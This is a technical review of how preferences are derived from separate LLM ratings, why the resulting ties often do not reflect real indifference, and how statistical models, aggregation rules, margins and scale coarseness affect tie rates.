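# Preferences derived from separate LLM ratings, and how to test whether ties are real indifference

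## Ratings, choices and ties

A large language model (LLM) can rate almost anything, such as how good an essay is or how much it would like to do a task. Researchers use these ratings to work out preferences. They ask the model to score each option in a separate prompt and count the option with the higher score as the preferred one. The method takes little compute and is common, especially where one model grades another's answers, but it produces many ties.

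Suppose a model rates two summaries of the same news article in separate prompts, on a scale from 1 to 10, and gives each an 8. Going by the scores, it has no preference. But when a researcher puts both summaries in one prompt and asks which is better, the model picks the second. Perhaps the model could tell the summaries apart all along, and the ten-point scale was too coarse to register the difference. Or perhaps it values them equally and picked one only because the question required a choice. The two 8s are consistent with both explanations, so deciding between them requires other evidence.

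In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 score chatbot answers from 0 to 100 and then compare 7,000 pairs of them directly, with "tie" as an allowed answer. The scores tied in 59.8% of pairs, but GPT-5 answered "tie" in only 3.9% of the direct comparisons. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although reference labels favoured one of the answers. When shown both answers, GPT-5 named a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, and its accuracy against the labels was 78.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing, so most of these score ties can't have been indifference.

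*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson from tests of two smaller OpenAI models. Each model scored two strong answers to each of 29 questions fifty times and compared each pair fifty times. The average scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, yet the models still picked winners, and on average 13.6% of the repeated verdicts disagreed with the majority verdict for the same pair. Yagubyan concludes that direct choices can overstate the evidence for a difference. That may be right, but the answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so the scale left little room for a gap.

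### The terms

A *separate rating* is a number the model gives to one option in a prompt that shows no other option. A *direct choice* is the model's answer when it sees two options together and is asked which is better or which it prefers. A direct choice is a *forced choice* if "equal" is not an allowed answer. Papers on LLM judges mostly call separate ratings "pointwise" and direct choices "pairwise". A *derived preference* is a preference that a researcher computes from the separate ratings of two options.

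A *tie* is a pair for which the rule in use returns no winner, whatever the cause, and the *tie rate* is the share of compared pairs that are ties. For example, two options that both score 8 are tied if the rule picks the higher printed score, but the same pair may well have a winner if the rule averages fifty ratings of each option.

A model is *indifferent* between two options if it values them equally, so that any improvement it can detect in one makes it prefer that one. Experimenters can test for this effect, which also distinguishes indifference from incomparability, where the model neither prefers one option nor values the two equally. Two options can easily receive the same rating without the model being indifferent between them. For example, *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes answers of different quality that both receive a 4 on a five-point scale.

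### Where a score comes from

A language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a numeral) at a time. When the prompt ends with a request for a score, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it then prints a score, such as 8, by either taking the most probable token or drawing one at random according to the probabilities. The *score distribution* is the set of probabilities the model gives to each possible score.

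Suppose the probabilities for the first summary are 0.35 for a 7, 0.55 for an 8 and 0.10 for a 9, and for the second 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. If the software takes the most probable token, both summaries get an 8, although their averages are 7.75 and 8.10. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compare several rules for deriving a preference from two such distributions and find that taking only the most probable score produces the most ties. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes the same problem with yes-or-no verdicts. A sampled "yes" keeps only one bit of information about the probability behind it, so rankings built on such verdicts contain many ties.

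The distribution is narrower when the model writes out its reasoning before the score, because the reasoning tends to follow one line of argument. On a standard set of answer pairs with human labels, Wang, Zhang and Choi found that GPT-4o's separate ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, had an average standard deviation of 0.103 without written reasoning and 0.039 with it. The distribution therefore adds much less to the printed score when the model reasons first.

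Getting at the probabilities takes some care:

- The score has to be found first. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) reads off the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5" at the place where the score stands, which means skipping stray digits in the reasoning ("Step 2").
- Commercial interfaces often return only the few most probable tokens. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) requests the top five, keeps those that are valid scores and rescales them, so that 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.
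- On a scale from 0 to 100 a score may take up several tokens. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a judge model that wrote its scores digit by digit, so that a reading of the first token alone would have turned 85 into 8.

When no probabilities are available, a researcher can ask the same question many times and count the answers, as Yagubyan did. This requires more calls and adds sampling noise.

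### Latent value

Choices vary too. An LLM or a person may pick a different option when asked about the same pair again. Statistical models of choice account for this by assuming that each option has an unobserved *latent value* and treating each answer as a noisy reading of those values.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), worked out the first of the two standard versions for such things as the quality of handwriting. Each time a judge looks at a specimen, its apparent excellence comes out a little higher or lower than usual. The judge prefers whichever specimen seems better at that moment. If these fluctuations follow a normal distribution and are independent of each other, the probability that the judge prefers x to y is

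$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where μ is the average latent value of an option, σ is the size of its fluctuations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance into a probability. In the simplest version, Thurstone's "Case V", every σ is the same and serves as the unit of measurement.

The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a positive "worth" π and sets

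$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

The logarithm of π then serves as the latent value. Bradley (1982) shows in *Paired Comparisons* that the model amounts to Thurstone's Case V with a logistic curve instead of a normal one, and notes that the two give very similar results in practice.

Bradley's worked example is a taste test of four variants of one product. Tasters chose variant 2 over variant 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80%. Taken alone, that result implies that variant 2 has four times the worth of variant 1 under Bradley-Terry, and that they are about 1.19 units apart under Case V. Fitting Bradley-Terry to all the comparisons gives variants 1 to 4 worths of 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. No taster compared variants 3 and 4, but the model predicts that variant 3 would win 0.229/(0.229 + 0.143), or about 62% of the time.

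In this basic form, neither model allows the answer "equal". Two options with the same latent value produce an even split over many choices. Thurstone assumed that a judge's choice follows the direction of any difference, however small, but conceded that this is probably not quite correct for very small differences. So an even split can also occur when the options differ by less than the question's *resolution*, the smallest difference in latent value that a way of asking can register.

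When a model rates options separately, each rating covers an interval of the latent scale, so all options in the interval for 8 get an 8. If the model maps a wide range of latent values into a narrow range of ratings (*scale compression*), each rating covers more of the latent scale and ties are frequent, whether or not the model is indifferent.

### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied Thurstone's model to language models' own preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and presented them in pairs to 23 models. The forced-choice prompt asks which state of the world the model would prefer and allows only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders, repeated each prompt ten times in most experiments, and pooled the answers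 into a proportion for each pair. They then fitted a μ and σ for each outcome to these proportions.

Asking about all pairs would have been expensive, so the procedure goes in rounds:

1. Draw a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, ask the model about them, and fit a first set of utilities.
2. Among the pairs not yet asked, pick those whose fitted averages lie close together and whose outcomes have so far appeared in few comparisons.
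3. Ask about these, add the answers, fit again, and repeat.

Much of the effort therefore goes into near-ties, where another answer is most informative. Mazeika and colleagues tested how well the fitted utilities predict held-out choices. Accuracy rises with model size, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples form a cycle, where the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

The fit alone doesn't identify indifference. A proportion near one half can occur when two averages are close, but also when they differ and the fluctuations are large. A model that always answers "A", whichever option is listed there, also produces an even split once the two orders are pooled. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this habit as a model's way of expressing indifference, but that interpretation needs its own evidence.

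Later studies have used variations of this approach. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, fitted one utility per task for a pool of 6,000 tasks, randomizing the order of each pair. When they told the model to play an evil character, its utilities correlated slightly negatively (−0.146) with those of the default assistant. A utility fitted this way therefore describes a model under a particular prompt. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, used Bradley-Terry with an extra term for bias toward the first or second position, and found that this bias was large in several of their 20 models.

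### Judging texts and reporting preferences

Derived preferences serve two purposes, and the evidence available for each is quite different.

In the first, the model is a judge that scores essays, summaries or other models' answers to determine which text is better. Researchers can check its judgments against outside labels, usually human verdicts. Landesberg did this and showed that GPT-5's direct choices on tied pairs were mostly informative. Their accuracy rose from 66.3% where the labels for the two answers were close together to 94.1% where they were far apart, which is hard to explain if the model was picking at random. The labels have limits too, since Landesberg took them as given from an earlier project and they tied in 16.1% of pairs in the study's main benchmark.

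The second purpose is to learn what the model itself prefers, such as which task it would rather do or which outcome it would rather see. If a model rates two tasks 8 and then chooses one, there is no correct label to check the choice against, so researchers can at best compare several measures. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, first asked models what they would like to talk about, then let them move around a virtual building whose rooms held messages on those topics, coding problems, repetitive chores or criticism. Stated interests correlated with behaviour, more clearly in some models and conditions than in others.

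Such agreement is evidence, but it rests on assumptions that Tagliabue and Dung spell out. Self-reports are informative only if the model has preferences it can introspect, understands the question and is motivated to answer accurately. Behaviour is informative only if it reflects preferences rather than, say, a habit of pleasing people. When measures disagree, any of these assumptions may be false. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues avoid part of the problem by making the model carry out the task it picks. They also define a preference as a stable disposition to choose, which leaves open whether the model feels anything.

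### Why researchers ask for separate ratings

Even if direct choices pick up differences that ratings miss, ratings are still useful, first because they take far fewer calls to the model for a long list. Scoring n options takes n calls, while asking about every pair takes n(n−1)/2, or twice that with both orders. For the 500 outcomes of Mazeika and colleagues, that is 500 calls against 124,750. With ten ratings of each outcome and ten answers per pair in each order, it is 5,000 against about 2.5 million. The 6,000 tasks of Gilg and colleagues form nearly 18 million pairs. Adding an option to a finished list of n takes one more rating, or n more comparisons. *Utility Engineering* greatly reduces the number of comparisons by selecting pairs in rounds, but many preferences then come from the fitted model and not from an answer.

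Separate ratings also prevent position bias within a pair, because the model rates each option on its own. Position bias is the tendency to favour whichever option stands in a particular place, and *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) calls it by far the most-discussed failure of LLM judges. In Yagubyan's data, GPT-4o-mini gave the first answer the majority of its votes on 21 of 29 questions.

Preferences derived from ratings are also always consistent with each other. If A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A scores higher than C, and the same holds for equal scores. Direct choices can contradict each other. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, *TrustJudge* found that 15.22% of small sets of answers contained a contradiction, either a preference cycle or a case where A equals B and B equals C but A does not equal C. Most of the contradictions involved a verdict of "equal".

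## Ways of turning separate scores into a preference

A researcher needs a rule to turn two score distributions into a winner or a tie, and the choice of rule can change the result. Suppose a model rates three options on a five-point scale. It always gives A a 3. It gives B a 2 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, and it gives C a 1 with probability 0.4 and a 4 with probability 0.6. Any of the three can come first, depending on the rule.

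### The rules

The simplest rule compares *single scores*. The model prints one score per option, the higher score wins, and equal scores tie. If the software draws each score at random, the outcome depends partly on chance. One draw per option gives the order C, A, B with probability 0.36, the orders A, B, C and B, C, A with probability 0.24 each, and B, A, C with probability 0.16.

The other rules use the distribution itself, or an estimate of it from repeated ratings. In the formulas, X and Y are the scores of options x and y.

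- The *mode* is an option's most probable score. Software that always takes the most probable token prints the mode, and a majority vote over repeated ratings estimates it. Comparing modes gives the order C (4), A (3), B (2).
- The *median* is the lowest score at which the cumulative probability reaches one half. In this example the medians are the same as the modes.
- The *mean* weights each score by its probability, so that E[X] = Σ k·P(X = k). B has a mean of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2, A of 3.0 and C of 2.8, so the order is B, A, C.
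- Under *probability of superiority*, x wins if a score drawn for x is more likely to be above an independently drawn score for y than below it, that is, if P(X > Y) > P(Y > X).
- Under *means with a margin*, x wins only if E[X] − E[Y] is greater than a fixed number ε. If the two means differ by ε or less, the pair is a tie.

Probability of superiority gives no ranking in the example, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A outscores B when B scores 2, which has probability 0.60. B outscores C when B scores 5 (0.40) or when B scores 2 and C scores 1 (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24), for a total probability of 0.64. C outscores A when C scores 4, which has probability 0.60.

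Wang, Zhang and Choi define several other rules. One rounds each mean to the nearest whole score. Another compares first percentiles, so an option gets a low score if it has at least a 1% chance of a low score. A third, the risk-averse mean, lowers each mean by a measure of how far the scores tend to fall below it. The table shows the results of these rules and the basic rules for the example.

| Rule | A | B | C | Result |
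|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 3 | 2 | 4 | C, A, B |
| Median | 3 | 2 | 4 | C, A, B |
| Mean | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | B, A, C |
| Rounded mean | 3 | 3 | 3 | three-way tie |
| First percentile | 3 | 2 | 1 | A, B, C |
| Risk-averse mean | 3.00 | 2.27 | 1.66 | A, B, C |
| Probability of superiority | – | – | – | cycle |
| Mean, margin 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | B beats C, A ties with both |

Which order is right depends on what the scores mean. The mean treats all steps on the scale as equal, so going from 4 to 5 counts as much as going from 2 to 3. If a 5 stood for only 4.4 on an evenly spaced scale, B's mean would be 2.96 and A would come first instead of B. Modes, medians and probability of superiority use only the order of the scores, so changing the spacing between scores doesn't affect them, but they also ignore how much better a 5 is than a 4.

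Computing the mean also requires more than the printed score. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, in which the judge wrote its scores from 0 to 100 digit by digit, abandoned the mean and used the printed scores, which were round numbers.

### Transitivity comes from the arithmetic

Most of these rules assign one fixed number to each option and treat the option with the higher number as preferred. Such preferences are always *transitive*, meaning they can't form a cycle, and two options that both tie with a third also tie with each other. This would hold even if the numbers were random or were the lengths of the options' descriptions.

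The absence of cycles in preferences derived from ratings is therefore no evidence that the model has coherent values. It is some evidence when the model chooses between options directly, because those choices could have contradicted each other. Mazeika and colleagues used direct choices, so their finding of cycles in fewer than 1% of triples is some evidence that the largest models have coherent values. A researcher who has only ratings has to test for coherence another way, such as by checking whether the order stays the same when the wording or scale changes.

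In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) try two other ways of scoring a response. In the first, they ask the judge whether the response is good and use the probability of "yes" as the score. In the second, they train a probe, a small classifier that predicts quality from the judge's internal activations. Both methods produce finer scores than a five-point scale and also guarantee transitive preferences.

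Preferences can form cycles when the rule doesn't assign each option a fixed number, as with probability of superiority, or when a researcher draws new scores for every comparison. In the example, three comparisons with new scores each time would form a cycle about 29% of the time, slightly more often than three coin flips would (25%).

Probability of superiority can't produce a cycle in Thurstone's model. If the fluctuations are normal, x beats y more than half the time exactly when x has the higher mean, so probability of superiority and the mean always give the same preference. The cycle in the example depends on distributions that are skewed in opposite directions, with B usually scoring below its own mean and C usually scoring above its own.

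### How the mean compares with the mode

Wang, Zhang and Choi tested the rules on four judges: GPT-4o (August 2024 version), Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained for judging. The judges rated pairs of answers from two standard collections, RewardBench (2,985 pairs) and MT-Bench (the 1,132 pairs on which all human judgments agreed), on a scale from 1 to 9. They did this both with and without writing a short explanation before the score. A rule earned one point for picking the correct winner, half a point for a tie and nothing for picking the wrong winner.

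The study also included two settings in which the judge saw both answers and either scored them together or named the better one. Four judges, three settings, two kinds of prompt and five sets of pairs (four of them parts of RewardBench) made 120 cases. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of these, including 33 of the 40 that used separate ratings.

Written reasoning greatly reduced the mean's advantage over the mode. With separate ratings and no reasoning, the mean was ahead in 19 of 20 cases, and its overall lead on RewardBench was 4.0 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7.1 for Llama, 9.4 for Mistral and 9.2 for Prometheus. With reasoning, it was ahead in 14 of 20, and the leads shrank to 2.3, 3.1, 3.4 and 0.3 points. Reasoning narrows the score distribution, so the mean is close to the mode. Dropping the reasoning raised the mean's accuracy by 6.5 points on average and the mode's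 by only 1.4.

Ties account for most of the mean's lead. The next table gives the tie rates of four rules on RewardBench without written reasoning, on 9-point and 99-point scales. The figure in brackets is the mean's accuracy on the pairs that the rule ties.

| Rule | GPT-4o, 9 points | GPT-4o, 99 points | Llama-3.1-8B, 9 points | Llama-3.1-8B, 99 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 17% (72%) | 20% (73%) | 35% (69%) | 24% (70%) |
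| Median | 17% (70%) | 9% (62%) | 29% (67%) | 11% (67%) |
| Rounded mean | 16% (67%) | 3% (53%) | 26% (64%) | 7% (61%) |
| First percentile | 16% (66%) | 8% (60%) | 23% (65%) | 8% (57%) |

On the nine-point scale, the mean is more accurate than the mode mainly because it breaks ties, and it adds little on pairs where the modes differ. GPT-4o's modes tied in 17% of pairs, and the mean favored the right answer in 72% of these. A tie counts as half correct, so breaking these ties with the mean raises accuracy by about 0.17 × (72 − 50) = 3.7 percentage points, out of a total lead of 4.0. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 of 7.1 points.

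A finer scale doesn't prevent ties between modes. GPT-4o's modes tied slightly more often on a 99-point scale than on a 9-point one, and the means still ordered most of the tied pairs correctly. Landesberg similarly found that GPT-5's printed scores often tied even on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4o's rounded means tied in only 3% of pairs on the 99-point scale, and in those pairs the unrounded mean was right 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. A tie between rounded means on a fine scale is therefore a much more plausible sign of indifference than a tie between modes, although the two items could also differ in a way the ratings don't reflect.

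The choice among rules that keep the decimals matters much less. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, again without reasoning, the risk-averse mean reached 88.4%, the plain mean 88.0% and probability of superiority 87.8%. Rounding the plain mean to one of nine scores lowered its result to 85.2%.

Even the mean discards information. *TrustJudge* includes a formal argument that the mean can distinguish distributions with the same mode, but different distributions can share a mean. For example, an option that scores 2 or 4 with equal probability has a mean of 3, the same as A.

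### Newer tests

Later studies mostly confirm the advantage of the mean. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B score answers from 1 to 5 and compared the scores with human ones. For GPT-4o with reasoning and full scoring criteria, the most probable score had a correlation of 0.635 with the human scores. Sampling five scores raised the correlation to 0.647 for the majority score, 0.648 for the median and 0.666 for the mean. The mean had the highest correlation for both models and every version of the prompt. Yamauchi and colleagues attribute this to cases where the judge's scores are split between 4 and 5. The mean can then fall between the two, while the median or majority of five scores has to be one or the other.

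The two studies seem to disagree about the effect of written reasoning. Yamauchi and colleagues found that it made almost no difference to GPT-4o's mean scores when the prompt included full criteria and a reference answer (0.666 with reasoning, 0.664 without), but helped when the prompt included neither (0.487 against 0.422). Wang, Zhang and Choi found large losses with smaller judges but little change with GPT-4o, where the mean's accuracy on RewardBench was 87.4% with reasoning and 88.0% without. The methods also differ. Wang, Zhang and Choi read the distribution after a single explanation, whereas five sampled ratings come with five explanations, so averaging them can recover some of the spread that a single explanation removes.

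Girrbach and colleagues compared probability-weighted means with printed ten-point scores on a wide range of answer pairs. The means generally did as well or better, improving average accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. The exceptions were Qwen3 14B, whose probabilities were a poor guide to quality, and Prometheus 2, which failed because it didn't follow the instruction to print only a rating. For both models, a probe on the internal activations worked better.

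*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) tested both methods with the much larger Qwen3-235B. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, the mean reached 0.744, against 0.698 for the most probable score. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the mean matched human verdicts more often (62.7% against 60.4%), but its rank correlation was slightly lower (0.67 against 0.70).

*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026), the newest comparison, covers six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100. In most runs, the mean score correlated better with human scores than the most probable score did. No scale was best overall, and each came first for at least one combination of model and dataset.

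All these comparisons used GPT-4o or open-weight models. When a model reasons at length before it answers, the score distribution from one run is probably narrow, so taking the mean would help mainly across several runs.

Accuracies from different studies are also hard to compare, because researchers count ties differently. Wang, Zhang and Choi give half a point for a tie. Girrbach and colleagues break ties at random, which has the same effect on average. They point out that a judge that gets 40% of all pairs right, gets 10% wrong and ties on the other half would reach 65% accuracy. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) uses the mean of repeated scores from 1 to 10 to pick the best of four answers, and counts any tie for first place as an error. If ties counted as errors in Wang, Zhang and Choi's test, the accuracy of GPT-4o's modes would fall from 84.0% to about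 75.5%, while the mean would lose very little because it seldom ties.

### Margins and intransitive ties

Exact ties between means are rare, so comparing means produces a preference even when the difference is a thousandth of a point. Treating differences smaller than a set margin as ties prevents this, but the ties are then not always transitive. Suppose three options have means of 3.0, 3.4 and 3.8, and the margin is 0.5. The first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the third beats the first by 0.8. These ties can't both mean equal value, because the first and third options would then be equal too.

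R. Duncan Luce's *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956) describes someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five, and 401 cups that run from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. The drinker can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and so has no preference between them. Luce called this indifference, but the drinker doesn't value neighbouring cups strictly equally, since the small differences add up to a clear preference for the first cup over the last.

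A *semiorder* is a set of preferences with this structure. Its ties can be intransitive, but its preferences can't be, and two further conditions limit how ties and preferences combine:

1. If x beats y and y beats z, then any other option w either loses to x or beats z.
2. If x beats y and z beats w, then x beats w or z beats y.

A fixed margin always satisfies both conditions. In the first, x and z must be more than two margins apart, so w can't be within one margin of both. Conversely, if preferences over a finite set of options form a semiorder, some set of numbers with a single fixed margin reproduces them.

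The semiorder that a margin produces also follows from arithmetic, so finding one in preferences derived this way reveals nothing about the model. Direct choices that allow "equal" could violate the semiorder conditions, so the conditions are worth testing there. *TrustJudge* counts intransitive ties as contradictions, but semiorders allow them, and one would expect them from a judge with limited resolution.

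### Choosing the margin from data

A margin of 0.5 is arbitrary. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) introduced *tie calibration*, a way to choose the margin for programs that score machine translations. Expert translators often give two translations the same score, mostly because neither contains an error. In the English–German data, they did so for 53% of pairs. Scoring programs that output decimals almost never tie, so they need a margin to match the experts' ties.

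Tie calibration works as follows:

1. For every pair of translations, compute the difference between the program's two scores. Each difference that occurs is a candidate for ε.
2. For each candidate, declare all pairs with a difference of ε or less to be ties.
3. Compute the share of pairs on which the program agrees with the human scores, counting a tie as correct if the humans also tied.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest agreement.

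In a small example from the paper, humans score six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, and a program scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Without a margin, the program's rankings match the human ones on 9 of 15 pairs. These are the pairs that include either of the last two translations, and the program misses all six ties among the first four. A margin of 1, which treats scores that differ by 1 or less as tied, recovers three of those ties but turns two correct rankings into false ties, for a total of 10 matches. A margin of 2 also gives 10, and larger margins give fewer.

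On the real English–German data, the best program agreed with the humans on 60.5% of pairs after calibration. A dummy program that declared every pair a tie reached 53.4%. GEMBA is a method that asks a language model for a separate quality score. It reached 57.3% with GPT-4 and a fitted margin of 4 points, and 54.5% with GPT-3.5 and a margin of 15. With GPT-4, it already tied 69.6% of pairs without a margin.

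The fitted margin depends heavily on the data. Deutsch and colleagues compared margins fitted to the 2021 and 2022 data for one program, BLEURT-20. The English–German margins differed by 0.03, and swapping them changed the agreement by about 2% in relative terms. The Chinese–English margins didn't transfer between years, probably because humans had tied only 23% of the pairs in 2021 but 41% in 2022. A single margin also assumes that a given difference means the same thing everywhere on the scale. In one program they examined, the added ties were mostly between high-scoring translations, where the humans had often found no errors in either translation.

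Tie calibration therefore finds the margin that best reproduces the ties in someone else's labels. This is useful for a judge of texts, but it doesn't measure the judge's own indifference. A model's own preferences have no outside labels to fit. A researcher could instead fit the margin to the model's direct choices, with "equal" as an allowed answer, but a margin can only add ties. In Landesberg's data, GPT-5's printed scores already tied far more often than GPT-5 answered "tie", so no margin could make the two rates match.

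## How many ties a coarse scale produces by itself

Any scale with fewer scores than options produces ties. If a model rates 500 outcomes from 1 to 10, many of them must share a score, even if the model values all 500 differently. A researcher therefore can't tell much from a tie rate without working out how many ties the scale would produce anyway.

### Ties between unrelated options

Let p_k be the share of all ratings that are the score k. If the scores of two options are independent draws from this distribution, both are k with probability p_k², and the chance of a tie is the sum over all scores:

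$$P(\text{tie}) = \sum_k p_k^2$$

If five scores are used equally often, the tie rate is 5 × 0.2² = 20%. Uneven use raises it. Suppose 2% of ratings are 1s, 5% are 2s, 13% are 3s, 55% are 4s and 25% are 5s. The tie rate is then 0.0004 + 0.0025 + 0.0169 + 0.3025 + 0.0625, or about 38%, mostly from pairs of 4s. In a finite list the rate is slightly lower, because no option is paired with itself. A hundred options with these shares form 4,950 pairs, of which 1,874 (37.9%) tie.

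Equal use gives the fewest ties possible. For a scale with K permitted scores,

$$\sum_k p_k^2 = \frac{1}{K} + \sum_k \left(p_k - \frac{1}{K}\right)^2$$

and the last term is zero only if all scores are equally common.

The inverse of the tie rate is the *effective number of levels*, the number of equally used scores that would produce the same tie rate. In the example it is 1/0.385, or about 2.6, although the scale has five scores and the model uses all of them.

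In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) measured this for three LLM judges that scored the same 15,406 chatbot answers. The table shows the ranges across the three judges.

| Format | Permitted scores | Scores used | Effective levels | Tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 2 | 2 | 1.7–2.0 | 50–58% |
| 1 to 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.3–4.2 | 24–30% |
| 0 to 100 | 101 | 33–37 | 7.0–9.9 | 10–14% |

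The longest scale permits twenty times as many scores as the five-point scale but has only about two to three times as many effective levels. The number of different scores used is also a poor guide, because it counts a score that appears once the same as one that appears thousands of times, and because it depends on the number of answers. When Gondara and colleagues kept only a third of the answers, one judge's count of different scores fell from 37 to about 28, while its effective number of levels stayed at 7.0.

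If a model used 20 scores equally often, only 5% of independent pairs would tie. Landesberg counted about 20 different scores from GPT-5, yet 66.5% of pairs tied. The number of scores can't explain that, so GPT-5 must have used them very unevenly, or the paired answers must have been much more alike than random ones, or both.

### Ties between options a known distance apart

The sum of squares gives the chance of a tie between two options picked at random. For two options whose latent values differ by a known gap d, the chance of a tie requires a different calculation.

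Suppose each score covers an interval of width w on the latent scale, and nothing is known about where the boundaries lie. The lower option is then equally likely to be anywhere in its interval. Call its distance from the bottom of the interval u, which lies between 0 and w. The higher option is at u + d, so it gets the same score only if u is less than w − d. The chance of that is

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{w-d}{w} = 1 - \frac{d}{w} \quad \text{for } d < w$$

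and zero for larger gaps. *On Bochner's and Polya's Characterizations of Positive-Definite Kernels* (2016) uses the same formula for two points on a randomly placed grid.

With a gap of 0.3w, nearly a third of a category, the two options tie 70% of the time even though the model values one more than the other. If every pair in a study had a gap of this size, the tie rate would be 70% without a single case of indifference.

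In practice, scores may cover intervals of different widths. Suppose latent values are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the five scores cover intervals of 0.2, 0.5, 1.3, 5.5 and 2.5, which produces the shares in the earlier example. Take pairs with a gap of 2, where the lower option is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 8. Both options get a 4 if the lower one is between 2.0 and 5.5, and both get a 5 if it is above 7.5, so half of these pairs tie. With five equal intervals, none of them would tie, so scale compression can hide gaps that five scores could otherwise show.

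The formula predicts more ties as options get closer in value, and judges behave this way. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models rated how relevant passages were to a search query. They gave the same rating to about 24% to 45% of pairs of passages with different true relevance grades, and did so more often when the grades were closer.

### Noise in the ratings

The gap formula assumes that an option gets the same rating every time. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) drops this assumption. In its model, as in Thurstone's, the impression behind a rating varies from one rating to the next, and the score depends on which of several bands that impression falls into.

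The gap formula can include noise in the same way. If the impressions have independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, the difference D between two of them is normal with mean d and standard deviation σ√2. The tie rate is then the average of max(0, 1 − |D|/w).

| Latent gap | No noise | σ = 0.2w | σ = 0.5w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 77% | 49% |
| 0.3w | 70% | 66% | 45% |
| w | 0% | 11% | 23% |

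Noise breaks some ties between options of equal value and creates some between options whose values are far apart. At σ = 0.5w, two equally valued options tie 49% of the time, and two that differ by 0.3w tie 45% of the time. Counting ties is an inefficient way to detect such small differences. Telling these two rates apart reliably would take about 4,000 pairs of ratings in each group (for 80% power at the 5% significance level), while comparing the average ratings of two options 0.3w apart would take only about 60 ratings of each.

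Noise of this kind is common. Girrbach and colleagues had 12 judge models rate each response ten times with random sampling. The most consistent judges gave a response its most common score in 70–80% of runs, while others did so in only 40–50%. If a response gets its most common score 75% of the time, two ratings of it agree only 56% to 63% of the time. Always taking the most probable token doesn't fully remove this noise. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, scored the same inputs three times with sampling turned off, and all three scores agreed in only 68.6% of cases.

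### Ties between answers to the same prompt

Researchers mostly compare answers to the same prompt, which tend to be more alike than answers picked at random. Human ratings show the same effect. In the data of Deutsch and colleagues, expert translators' scores tied much more often for two translations of the same sentence than for two translations picked from the whole collection:

| Language pair | Any two translations | Same source sentence |
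|---|---|---|
| English–German | 34% | 53% |
| Chinese–English | 26% | 42% |
| English–Russian | 22% | 44% |

The effect is about as large as the spread of the scores would suggest. Landesberg found that 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores was between prompts and 26% was between answers to the same prompt. Scores for two answers to the same prompt therefore typically differ by about half as much (√0.26 ≈ 0.51) as scores for answers to different prompts. If scores are roughly normal and the categories are narrow, halving the differences doubles the tie rate.

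Ties for first place are even more common, and they matter most when choosing the best of several answers. With four independent answers and seven to ten equally used levels, the top score would be tied 19% to 27% of the time. Gondara and colleagues found tied top scores in 40% to 47% of prompts on the 0–100 scale, with slightly fewer than four answers per prompt on average. Similar answers probably account for much of the excess, but heavy use of a few high scores would also add to it.

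### What a tie rate can show

When options are paired at random, comparing the observed tie rate with the sum of the squared rating frequencies can't test whether ties are real indifference. If both are computed from the same list of ratings, they agree regardless of what the model values, apart from a small correction for finite lists. A tie rate of 38% in such a list shows only how unevenly the model used the scale.

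A higher tie rate within prompts shows that the model rates answers to the same prompt more alike than random answers. The answers may be equally good, or the model may be responding mainly to the prompt, for example by giving low scores to every answer to a hard question.

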